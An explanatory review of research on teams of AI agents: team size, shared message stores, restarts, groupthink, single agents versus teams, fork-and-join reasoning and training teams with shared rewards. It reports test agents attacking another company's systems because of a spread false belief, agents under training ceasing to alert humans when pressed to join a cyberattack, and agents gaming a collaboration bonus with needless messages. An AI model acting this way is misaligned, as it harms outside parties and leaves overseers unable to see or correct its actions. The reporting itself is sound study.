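Agents in teams each used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, depending on the task, so 100 agents in teams can use more compute than 100 separate ones. Matching the compute by running more separate agents would probably change the comparison little, since 50 separate agents already achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved.

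The choice of model makes a bigger difference. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and teams were clearly ahead on only three. On the Carleson task, separate DeepSeek agents led by about a point, so the jump from 19.0 to 54.8 with Qwen reflects Qwen's difficulty with the task as much as the benefit of teamwork. The researchers also compared the Qwen teams with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, at equal dollar cost. With a budget that bought five Sol agents, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks.

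### Why a middle team size wins

On four tasks, Wang and colleagues also put all 100 agents in one team. Ten teams of ten beat the single team on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the single team scored lower than the best of 100 separate agents. Growing a single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four tasks. With 100 agents in total, teams of ten were best on three tasks, and two teams of 50 were best on the network task, where both teams reached the maximum score of 100.

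The expected-maximum formula for independent attempts also explains this pattern. If a team of k agents has a mean score μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k, a budget of B agents buys B/k teams, and the best of them is expected to score about

μ_k + σ_k·√(2 ln(B/k))

The first term is the benefit of teamwork, and the second is the benefit of having many teams to choose from. For one team of 100, B/k is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so only the mean remains. The table gives the second term for 100 agents, in standard deviations. The square root is too high for small numbers of teams, so the last column uses the exact value instead.

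| Team size | Number of teams | √(2 ln(B/k)) | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.80 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.45 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss from doubling team size grows with each doubling. It is 0.26 standard deviations from one agent to two, 0.38 from ten to twenty, and 0.56 from 50 to 100. The gain in the mean shrinks with each doubling, because the first few teammates bring new ideas, while the hundredth mostly repeats what others have tried and adds to the reading. The best team size is the point where the loss starts to exceed the gain. A larger budget favours larger teams, because the loss from using ten times as many agents per team falls from 0.97 standard deviations at a budget of 100 to 0.73 at a budget of 1,000.

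On the network task, a single agent has a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 agents should score 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. The measured score was 81.5. A team of ten has a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score 92.1. The measured score was 95.1.

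The formula is less accurate where scores do not follow a bell curve, and it predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks. On the advertising task, some agents failed badly, which lowered the mean to 62.0 and raised the standard deviation to 17.9. A larger standard deviation raises the formula's prediction for the best agent, even when the extra spread comes from low scores. The formula therefore predicted 106.9 for the best of 100 agents, on a scale that ends at 100, while the measured score was 77.3.

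There is also less evidence on team size than on whether small teams beat separate agents. Teams larger than ten ran on only four tasks, with one to five runs per size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, so a better forum might have changed the result. All the tasks had a scorer, and without one a system would have to work out which of the ten teams had done best.

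### Longer sessions and managers

In the first of two further experiments by Wang and colleagues, two agents that shared a forum for six hours scored 57.4 on average on the network task, while one agent that worked for 12 hours scored 52.7. The lone agent had already reached 52.0 after six hours, so the remaining time added little. But the better of two six-hour agents that worked separately scored 57.6, so the pair's advantage came from making a second attempt, and sharing added nothing measurable. The six-hour scores were taken from 12-hour runs, and an agent that expected to stop after six hours might have paced itself differently. The experiment covered only one task.

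In the second experiment, one agent managed the other nine, assigning work and collecting reports. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Managed teams did worse than both flat teams and separate agents at every budget on all three tasks reported. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while flat teams averaged 76.5.

Flat teams organised themselves to some extent. On the pollution task, where each agent could submit an answer only every two minutes, 86% of teams began to announce experiments before running them, so that no two agents would run the same one. In five of 707 forum runs, one agent gave most of the instructions throughout. In one of these, which Wang and colleagues read in full, the leader divided up the search and settled a disagreement with a single test, but it also kept one teammate mostly idle for about 50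 minutes. That team finished fourth of ten.

Agents often copied each other's answers. In one nine-agent run, six of the other eight agents resubmitted one agent's new best answer within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good answer quickly in a small team, but with 100 agents on one forum it probably ends the search early.

### Keeping the reading short

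If reading limits large teams, a better way to share findings should let them grow. Qi and colleagues built ScaleMAS for this purpose. Agents publish short messages to a common store and cite the earlier messages they relied on. A search returns a fixed number of messages, however many the store holds, and ranks them by relevance and by how often other agents have recently cited them.

With Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to 16 raised accuracy from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research and from 24.0% to 56.0% on proving theorems in Lean. Gains stopped after eight agents on software bugs and mostly stopped after 16 on the theorems, where 128 agents solved just under 60%. On a fourth task, finding 20 contradictions planted in software manuals, the score rose with every doubling of the number of agents, from 4.1% for one to 50.9% for 128. That task suits large groups unusually well because the work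 is mostly reading, the evidence lies in separate documents, and wrong reports aren't penalized.

An experiment with four agents separated the effect of sharing from the effect of running more agents. Accuracy is in percent.

| Task | Shared store | Private stores | Separate agents, no store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 55.1 | 46.8 | 38.0 |
| Theorems in Lean | 42.0 | 38.0 | 36.0 |
| Software bugs | 80.0 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
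| Contradictions | 10.0 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

On web research, about half of the gain over separate agents came from giving agents a place to keep notes, which helps an agent even when no other agent reads them. Comparing teams with plain separate agents therefore overstates what the agents learn from one another. With eight agents, removing the ranking by citations lowered web-research accuracy from 60.0% to 40.8%, no better than showing matching messages in random order.

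Large groups also need to tolerate failures, since some agents will crash or stall. Adding one agent that failed at every step barely changed a ScaleMAS group's score. A system that routed all work through a coordinator lost more than half of its score when each agent randomly missed a fifth of its steps.

### Restarting a team that has stopped improving

An agent's own history can hold it back even when it reads little from others. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents working for hours on optimisation tasks made smaller and smaller changes. In a team of four, the typical edit fell from about 150 lines of code to 30, and the reasoning before each proposal fell from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. They propose stopping every agent at intervals, deleting its session and all earlier candidates, and restarting from the single best solution.

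On four tasks, a team of four DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents that restarted three times beat four separate agents at equal cost, by 10% on average. The team both communicated and restarted, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Another experiment isolated the effect of restarting. On a programming contest problem, runs that had stopped improving were either continued or restarted, with 30 more proposals per agent in both cases.

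| Arrangement | Gain if continued | Cost | Gain if restarted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Restarting helped every arrangement and roughly halved the cost, because a fresh agent does not reread a long history at every step. The team seemed to gain the most, but it started from a lower score, and its gain varied a lot between the three repeats (a standard deviation of 6.9 points). After the restart, the separate agents reached about 1,053,000 points and the team about 1,040,000, so communication did not clearly help on this problem. On another problem, from the Frontier-CS benchmark, the team was 13% ahead of separate agents before it restarted.

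### Groupthink

Copying a belief that nobody can check is riskier than copying a scored solution, which is fairly safe because the score shows whether it is good. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) recounts from an independent investigation that a few agents had misread a paper and concluded that the test's scorer would read their transcripts and reject unintended solutions. No such check existed, but the belief spread through a message board and helped motivate the attack.

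Pavlova and Tanaka built a game to study how such beliefs spread. Each agent sees a small piece of a national flag and guesses the country. Pairs of agents then exchange guesses and reasons, one message at a time, and the score is the share of agents that finally name the right country. With GPT-4o in every role, the share was highest with 16 agents. Groups of four more often agreed on the wrong country, which larger groups seldom did, but larger groups increasingly split into two camps. In one example with the French flag, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 split between France and Peru.

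Part of the explanation is the coverage formula, applied to evidence instead of answers. In one setting of the theory, a piece of the flag clearly identifies the true country 29% of the time, clearly suggests a particular wrong country 16% of the time, and is inconclusive the rest of the time. With four agents, there is a 25% chance that no agent has clear evidence for the true country, so the group may drift to any answer. With 16, that chance falls to 0.4%, but there is a 94% chance that at least one agent has clear evidence for the wrong country. Such agents rarely change their answers and keep persuading the undecided ones. In the theory, whether accuracy then falls also depends on which way the undecided agents lean.

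Sixteen agents is not a general optimum for teams. GPT-4o is an old model, and the two researchers warn against applying the game's results to deployed systems. The score also drops whenever agents in a group disagree. A group of 64 in which 60% of the agents name the right country scores 60%, although a majority vote would give the right answer every time.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) tested discussion groups on the Wason selection task, a classic logic puzzle. Groups of three had a final score of 0.789 and groups of five 0.798, a difference within chance. On three other tasks, the paper measured rates of harmful conformity between 60% and 80%. Separate teams limit this damage, because a mistake that spreads through one team's forum cannot reach the others, and a scorer can still pick a team that avoided it.

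### Teams against one agent with equal compute

Many reports of successful teams compare a team with a single agent that used far fewer tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, two researchers at Stanford, removed that advantage by giving both the same limit on thinking tokens. They also make a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team writes from C. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, says that

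I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages written from C cannot reveal more about Y than C itself does. Any way to guess Y from M is also open to a reader of C, who can write the same message and then make the same guess. The best possible error rate with C is therefore at least as low as with M.

The inequality holds for an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long contexts. It also assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has. Agents that search different documents or run different experiments gather evidence that no single context contains, so their messages can give the reader new information.

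In the experiments, four models from 2025 answered questions that require linking several facts. The table gives average accuracy for the single agent and three of the five team designs: a chain of agents that pass on partial results, a debate, and separate attempts with a judge.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Chain of agents | Debate | Separate attempts and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
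| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

From 500 tokens up, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied for best, and it used far fewer tokens than its limit allowed. At 10,000 tokens, only the chain of agents was clearly behind. Tran and Kiela also tested their theory by corrupting the context. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain overtook it at 70%.

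*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of tasks that require tools, compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations of model, task and arrangement. Limits on total steps were matched, and teams had at most four agents. The agents in a team either had no contact, discussed as peers, worked under a manager, or combined peer discussion with a manager. The table shows the relative change in success rate from the single agent.

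| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (manager) | +57% (no contact) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (no contact) |
| Office applications | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (no contact) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (no contact) | −19.2% (manager) |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixture) | −14.9% (no contact) |
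| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixture) | −70.0% (no contact) |

Overall, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. In financial analysis, agents can study company filings, news and operations separately. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, so a manager that divides them up only creates extra messages. The poor results from agents that had no contact with each other are not evidence against best-of-N, because the system joined their outputs together instead of choosing among them.

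Kim and colleagues also found that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger, and turns negative once that agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The trend is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the threshold is much less certain because it is the ratio of two estimated effects, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents, is indistinguishable from zero. Two of the six benchmarks also fit the threshold badly. Coordination barely helped on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored well below 45%, and helped a little on office applications, where it scored well above. The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in configurations it was not fitted to, so 45% is a rule of thumb at most. A likely reason for the trend is that a stronger agent leaves fewer failures for coordination to fix, while the overhead of coordination stays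 the same.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in a team of up to nine agents. Given the same number of output tokens, a single agent that thought for longer achieved about four-fifths of the team's gain across 12 benchmarks. The team reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Using a team did not help on coding benchmarks.

### When a team is worth its cost

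The studies with the largest gains and those with none used very different tasks, including in length, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues found that separate agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens, since a team first spends tokens on reading and coordination. The equal-budget comparison by Tran and Kiela stopped at 10,000 thinking tokens for the whole system, so it covers only the range where a team would be expected to lose. They also ran several Gemini versions with no token limit, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the chain of agents, the only team design in that test. But longer thinking helped little on their questions, as the single agent's average score barely rose beyond 1,000 tokens.

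Tasks also differ in whether agents can check progress along the way. Every level cleared in ARC-AGI-3 and every gap filled in the Carleson proof is a confirmed step that other agents can build on. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where partial solutions have no reliable score, Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. In debates on questions of fact, an agent also cannot tell whether another agent's different answer is better. The citations in ScaleMAS partly substitute for a scorer, but agents can also cite a popular mistake.

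A team suits material that is too large or too corrupted for one agent to use well in its context, such as manuals full of scattered contradictions, but not a question whose facts fit on one page. A long-running agent's context also fills up with its failed attempts, but restarting the agent fixes that without any teammates. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, restarting a single agent gained 4.5% for $3.44, and restarting the team gained 9.2% for $15.32. Wang and colleagues gave their lone agent 12 hours but let it keep its old files throughout, so their study does not show how much a team would outperform one agent that regularly starts afresh from its best result.

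## Training models to divide and coordinate their work

The first multi-agent systems relied on written instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which several instances of Claude search in parallel. Anthropic's prompt assigned the agents' roles, including one that handled only citations, and set how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected training to make such prompts unnecessary, as it had already done for the instruction to think step by step. Developers have since trained models to split the reasoning within one answer and, more recently, to work in teams.

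### Forks and joins inside one answer

In fork-and-join reasoning, the model writes a single text until it reaches work that it can split. It then writes a fork, a list of jobs between markers that the serving software recognises. The software starts one thread per job. Each thread can read the text before the fork but not what the other threads are writing. When all the threads have finished, the software joins their texts one after another, and the model, which can now read them all, goes back to writing a single text. It may fork again later.

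Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parason*, illustrate this with the puzzle of making 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10, using each number once. In its original chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 tried one expression after another, found an answer and then checked a few alternatives. The rewritten version has three threads.

| Thread | Job | Expressions tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make 4 from 9, 9 and 10, then multiply by 6 | 9 − (10 − 9) = 8; 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 = 21; 9 × (10 − 6) − 9 = 27; (9 + 9) × (10 − 6) = 72 |
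| 2 | Divide 9 × 10 and use the other numbers | 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24 |
| 3 | Look for simpler alternatives | (9 − 6) × (10 − √9), not allowed; 9 + 9 + 10 − 6 = 22; (9 × 9 − 10) ÷ 6 = 11.8 |

Each thread then forks again, with one branch per expression. Suppose restating the problem takes 40 tokens, listing the three jobs takes 60, naming an expression for a branch takes 10, testing an expression takes 30, and writing the final answer takes 20.

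| Arrangement | Total tokens | Critical path |
|---|---|---|
| One chain tests all eight expressions | 300 | 300 |
| Three threads, each testing its expressions in turn | 360 | 240 |
| Three threads that fork again | 440 | 190 |

The critical path in the last row runs through thread 1, which has the most expressions to name, and its length is 40 + 60 + 40 + 30 + 20 = 190 tokens. The answer arrives 1.6 times sooner for 47% more tokens. Thread 2 has the solution after 40 tokens, but the join can't begin until thread 1 finishes. The speed-up also depends on how thorough the single chain is. The solution is the fifth expression in this order, and a chain that stopped there would need only 210 tokens, so forking would save almost no time.

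### Teaching a model to fork

A model trained on sequential text has seen no examples of reasoning that splits into parallel threads, so researchers create them. In *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, Mahankali, Wen and Ma (2026) trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, to act as a director that assigns tasks to three workers.

First, the small model attempted each practice problem up to three times, and the researchers kept a correct solution if there was one. A stronger model then rewrote that solution with forks. It had to keep the original opening and copy the workers' text almost word for word, so that the result still resembled the small model's writing. Before each fork, it also had to explain why the jobs could run side by side, to avoid giving worker 2 a job that needs worker 1's answer. Software checked that the rewritten solution still reached the right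 answer and that the markers matched.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these examples. In the examples, worker 3's text follows worker 1's, so ordinary training would teach the model to use information that worker 3 will not have. To prevent this, the researchers hid the other workers' text from each worker during training. Fine-tuning taught the model the format but lowered its accuracy significantly.

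Reinforcement learning then had to restore the accuracy and shorten the critical path. If S₁ is the text before the fork, W₁ to W₃ are the workers' texts, S₂ is the text after the join, and vertical bars stand for length in tokens, then

critical path = |S₁| + max(|W₁|, |W₂|, |W₃|) + |S₂|

The reward counted correct answers and subtracted penalties for format errors and a long critical path. Training took four stages because several things went wrong. The first algorithm made the model's choice of nearly every token more random, and accuracy levelled off well below the starting model's. A second algorithm kept the randomness stable and improved accuracy, but not enough.

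Easy problems caused the remaining trouble. Training compares the attempts at each problem with one another, so when all of them are correct, they differ only in length and the model learns only to be brief. After a while the model stopped gaining accuracy and only got faster. Partway through training, the researchers began dropping problems that the model always solved, which shifted the emphasis back to accuracy.

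The finished model had a critical path 35% to 40% shorter than the original model's, at similar accuracy. On AIME 2024 the cut was 37.4%, and accuracy was slightly higher. If the total length stayed the same and the three workers wrote equal amounts, the workers wrote about 56% of the text. Three workers could shorten the path by at most two-thirds, and only if the director wrote nothing. A majority vote among three complete answers raised accuracy further, so forking inside an answer can be combined with running separate attempts. Both models scored below 50% on AIME 2024, far below current systems, and longer chains from stronger models may be easier or harder to divide.

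### Subtasks and alternatives

Parason trains the model to label each fork as either subtasks or trials. Subtasks are parts of a solution that are all needed, such as two distances in a geometry problem that go into one final formula. Trials are alternative routes to the same goal, of which one may be enough. Adding subtasks shortens the work but creates more places to fail, whereas adding trials makes success more likely. For example, if three branches each succeed independently 80% of the time, three subtasks all succeed only 51% of the time (0.8³), while at least one of three trials succeeds 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³).

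Zhang and colleagues studied the reasoning of nine models on the first 100 problems of two collections, OpenMathReasoning and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields). They classified the steps that could have run in parallel. The table shows the share of those steps that were trials for five of the models.

| Model | OpenMathReasoning | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
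| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 76.1% |

In all nine models, trials made up a larger share of the harder set. The figures for the last three models in the table are less certain because their developers hide the full reasoning, so the researchers had only summaries. Still, a system that forks only when a problem splits into required parts would miss more than half of the opportunities to fork on hard questions.

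Parason's training follows the same order as the director-and-workers method, starting with rewriting sequential traces, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. The rewritten traces follow a formal grammar, so software can always identify where a branch starts and ends and whether it is a subtask or a trial. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward depends on whether the answer is right, the length of the critical path, and the shares of tokens in subtask and trial branches. The training examples never mixed the two types within one fork structure, but the model learned to open trials inside subtasks.

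On mathematics tests including AIME 2024 and 2025, Parason was about 1.7 times faster on average, with accuracy that its developers call competitive. Under tight limits, it matched the accuracy of an 8,000-token critical path with a 2,000-token one. Mahankali and colleagues shortened the critical path by 35% to 40%, which is equivalent to a similar speed-up of about 1.5 to 1.7 times. Their figure is based on token counts, however, while Parason runs its branches as tool calls in an ordinary inference engine.

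Parason also keeps the text of every trial at the join, including the failures. This shows the model which routes are dead ends, but the model has to wait for the slowest trial even when the first one has already succeeded.

### Learning to join complete attempts

*ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains a model mainly to combine parallel attempts. The model immediately starts several complete attempts at the problem, then reads them all and writes a summary that gives the answer. The critical path is therefore no shorter than a normal chain of thought, so the gain has to come from accuracy rather than speed.

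The threads fork at the start because of an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model. The model was given the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems and continued from each opening 16 times. The more of the wrong solution it was given, the less often it reached the right answer. Forking only after the model has written a long opening could thus give every thread the same mistake.

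A stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, generated the training data by solving each problem several times. During fine-tuning, each attempt began with a randomly assigned numbered marker so that the model could later run more threads than any training example contained. The model also has to tell the threads apart when it writes the summary. Models encode each token's position in the text, and the 500th tokens of eight parallel threads would all have the same position. Wen and colleagues solved this by adding a learned signal for each thread. To write the summary, the model reuses the internal states that the threads have already computed, so it doesn't have to process their text again.

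With eight threads, average accuracy on mathematics tests was 12.3% higher than with sequential reasoning for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one. Latency rose by only 7.1%, because a lightly loaded chip can run eight threads almost as fast as one, but the model wrote about eight times as many tokens. The gains over a majority vote were 4.3% and 2.0%, so most of the improvement was available without training. The trained summary helps more on tasks such as proofs, where voting does not work.

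### Several rounds of short messages

A model that summarizes the threads by reading each one in full soon runs out of context. Thirty-two threads of 50,000 tokens each come to 1.6 million tokens, more than most models can take in at once. *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the conclusion of each thread and discards the reasoning before it. If each conclusion takes 1,000 tokens, all 32 fit in 32,000.

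PaCoRe works in rounds. In the first, many threads attempt the problem separately. Software cuts each thread down to its conclusion, and the next round's threads all read the problem together with those conclusions before they write their own full solutions. The last round has a single thread, whose conclusion is the answer. The largest setting uses 32 threads, then 4, then 1. (The Parason paper groups PaCoRe with systems that split problems into subtasks, but by its own definitions these threads are trials, since each attempts the whole problem.)

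A model gains little from seeing other threads' conclusions if it hasn't been trained to use them. Hu and colleagues found that on programming problems their starting model, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, hardly referred to those conclusions and solved the problem from scratch each time, a pattern they call "Reasoning Solipsism". When the answers were numbers, it tended to just pick the most common one.

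They trained the model on one step of the process. For each practice problem, the starting model wrote 24 solutions in advance. In training, the model received the problem with 16 to 24 of the solutions' conclusions, wrote an answer, and earned a reward if it was right. Choosing the most common conclusion would often earn the reward too, so they selected problems on which that would usually fail. In mathematics, they kept only problems where some conclusions were right but fewer than 9 of 24 on average. After 250 training updates, they narrowed the set to problems that the partly trained model solved only some of the time, then trained for 450 more updates. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar selection for a model that reads images, with 24 stored attempts per problem and the same final filter.

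The table shows results on HMMT 2025, a competition for school students that is harder than AIME.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 75.4% | 48,000 |
| Starting model, vote of 16 | 85.9% | 773,000 |
| Starting model, vote of 256 | 84.7% | 12.4 million |
| PaCoRe, 4 threads then 1 | 88.1% | 243,000 |
| PaCoRe, 16 threads then 1 | 92.9% | 869,000 |
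| PaCoRe, 32 threads, then 4, then 1 | 94.5% | 1.8 million |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 93.2% | 16,000 |

Voting stopped improving at 16 attempts, while PaCoRe was still gaining at 37 threads. The comparison somewhat favours PaCoRe, because its model had received 700 more training updates than the starting model, which produced the votes. A vote among attempts by the trained model would have shown how much of the gain came from the messages.

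The 37 threads wrote about 48,500 tokens each on average, so the critical path of three rounds is roughly 146,000 tokens, or about 45 minutes at 54 tokens a second. A single chain of 1.8 million tokens would take more than nine hours. GPT-5, a leading model from 2025, came within 1.3 points of the small model's score with less than a hundredth of the tokens. The small model also gained less outside mathematics. At the largest setting, it scored 78.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, up from 70.6% but below GPT-5's 83.5%. It scored 16.0% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5. Many of those questions depend on specialist knowledge, which running more copies of a model does not add.

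Hu and colleagues report that the trained model increasingly gave right answers even when every conclusion it read was wrong. They take this as proof of real synthesis. But they did not compare these answers with fresh attempts made without messages, so the model could equally have become better at solving the problems on its own. When Farmanfarmaian ran that comparison on an untrained model, the fresh attempts did better.

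In both ParaThinker and PaCoRe, a thread receives no information from the others until it has finished. In *BatchParScale*, Raaschou-jensen, Kaya and Elliott (2026) tried to remove this wait by letting threads read one another's internal states at a few chosen positions as they write. Their small models predicted text better than an earlier design whose streams exchanged no information until the end. On some tests, however, a thread that needed a specific fact from another thread did little better than chance, although the same model answered perfectly when the fact was in the thread's own text.

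### Training teams of agents

Developers have to train a team of agents as a group on tasks that last hours, during which the agents use tools and message one another at any time. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this for the agent swarm of its model Kimi K2.5, in which an orchestrator divides a task among up to a hundred sub-agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and froze the sub-agents' weights, because it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result and training them all together was unstable. Mahankali and colleagues add that the training first emphasized working in parallel and later accuracy.

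Zarov and colleagues trained every agent in Avalon-M1. One agent, the CEO, reads the task and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. They share files and a message board, and any agent can read another's full record of work.

The agents in a run share one reward. The software adds up their points and compares the total with the average of 16 runs at the same task. If the average is 40 points and one team earns 55, training reinforces every token the team wrote by the same amount, including those of an agent that contributed nothing.

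A shared reward alone gives agents no reason to work in parallel, because one agent that takes ten hours can earn as much as nine that take two. So each run had a deadline, two hours at first and just over five by the end, and the team kept whatever reward it had earned by then. The deadline works only for tasks with partial credit, such as software that passes some of its tests. A penalty also applied when the CEO hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. About 80% of training runs used a team, and the rest used one agent.

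The base model has 120 billion parameters and is the one NVIDIA used to build Nemotron 3 Super. The table gives percentage scores for the trained model with different numbers of hires, and for eight separate agents whose answers the same model then chose among.

| Benchmark | One agent | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires | 8 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 34.8 |
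| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 25.2 |
| Hard web searches | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 35.8 |
| Finance | 38.1 | 42.9 | 42.4 | 42.5 | 41.7 |
| Software bugs, hard set | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 49.4 |

On five of these six benchmarks, two or four hires did better than eight. Teams did clearly better than separate agents on professional tasks, where the agents could divide the work, but worse on web searches, where one lucky attempt in eight is often enough and the selector can recognise it. Across 14 benchmarks, the eight-hire team led the separate agents by less than a point on average. Running separate agents took about 1.8 times as long, because the selector had to wait for the slowest of eight full attempts and then read them all.

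Training also appears to have made teamwork useful. With eight hires, Avalon-M1 scored 3.6 points higher on average than it did as a single agent. The same system lowered Nemotron 3 Super's scores by 2.7 points and Inkling Small's by 5.2. Neither of those models had used the system's tools before the test, so part of their loss may be due to unfamiliarity with the tools rather than an inability to work with other agents. The researchers also lacked the compute to train a single-agent version of Avalon-M1 on the same tasks, so nobody knows how well it would have scored with ordinary training.

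The teams changed how they worked over the 200 training updates. On software projects, the share of hires with the title of lead engineer rose from about 1% to 11%. Early teams mostly split a program into components, while later teams more often gave one agent the main code and had others test and review it. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. These habits were not in the instructions, but the system did impose a CEO who hires, and the pre-training text contains many descriptions of human companies organised this way.

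Training also changed behaviour that the reward did not measure. In three invented scenarios, the agents almost always refused to do harm, but in two of them they reported problems to humans less often as training went on. When other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, the share of runs in which one of them alerted the people in charge fell from 77% early in training to zero. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because no training task rewarded reporting to anyone outside the team, but they did not test that explanation.

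### Dividing the credit

Rewarding a team as a whole makes it hard to learn which agent's choices mattered, a difficulty that researchers call credit assignment. Suppose the team's reward is the sum of what n agents contribute, and that these contributions vary independently and by the same amount. The correlation between one agent's contribution and the shared reward is then

1/√n

which is 0.33 for nine agents and 0.1 for 100. Finding out whether a choice by one agent helped takes about n times as many runs as it would if that agent had its own score. Shared weights recover some of the loss, since every run contains n agents' choices to learn from, but it also costs about n times as many tokens.

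Free riding follows from the same problem. If three agents can finish a task, six others can idle and still receive the full reward. Copies of one model gain nothing by idling, but training will reinforce their idle text along with the useful work, and only a lower team score can discourage it. Avalon-M1's hiring penalty does not prevent this, because it depends on how many agents are hired and not on what they do.

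One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference between the team's score and an estimate of what the team would have scored without that agent. If a team scores 10, and would score 4 without agent A and 10 without agent B, then A gets 6 and B gets 0. The estimate takes a lot of compute, since replaying a nine-agent run once without each member means nine more runs. The method also fails when two agents do the same necessary job, because removing either one leaves the score unchanged and so neither gets credit.

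Moonshot's solution avoids most of the problem by keeping the sub-agents fixed, so any improvement must come from the orchestrator or from chance. However, the sub-agents never learn to write better reports or to ask for help. DeepSeek takes a third approach with V4.1 Flash. According to Zarov and colleagues, it adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness to the team's reward. But agents can earn the collaboration bonus by exchanging unnecessary messages.

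Avalon-M1 shows that a plain shared reward can work for nine agents, but training took many runs. Each update at first used 3,200 runs, 16 on each of 200 tasks, and later updates used as many as 900 tasks. Long runs, many agents and a wide mix of tasks all make the training signal noisier, and the researchers doubt whether the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

Training agents with a shared reward did not make them cooperate in general. In a game where each agent decides how much of its money to pay into a common pool, average contributions reached 81% halfway through training, fell to 31%, and ended at about half. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. In another game, the share of agents that chose a risky joint hunt over a small safe payoff fell from 98% to 56%. Those that chose the safe payoff mostly reasoned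 that too few others would join the hunt. Unlike the training, these games give each agent its own payoff.

### Models that fall back on working alone

OpenAI runs the largest teams of agents but has said less about its methods than the academic groups. In September 2026 interviews collected by Understanding AI, Noam Brown said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to send messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train". He said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from peers distracted them, so they seemed to prefer working solo.

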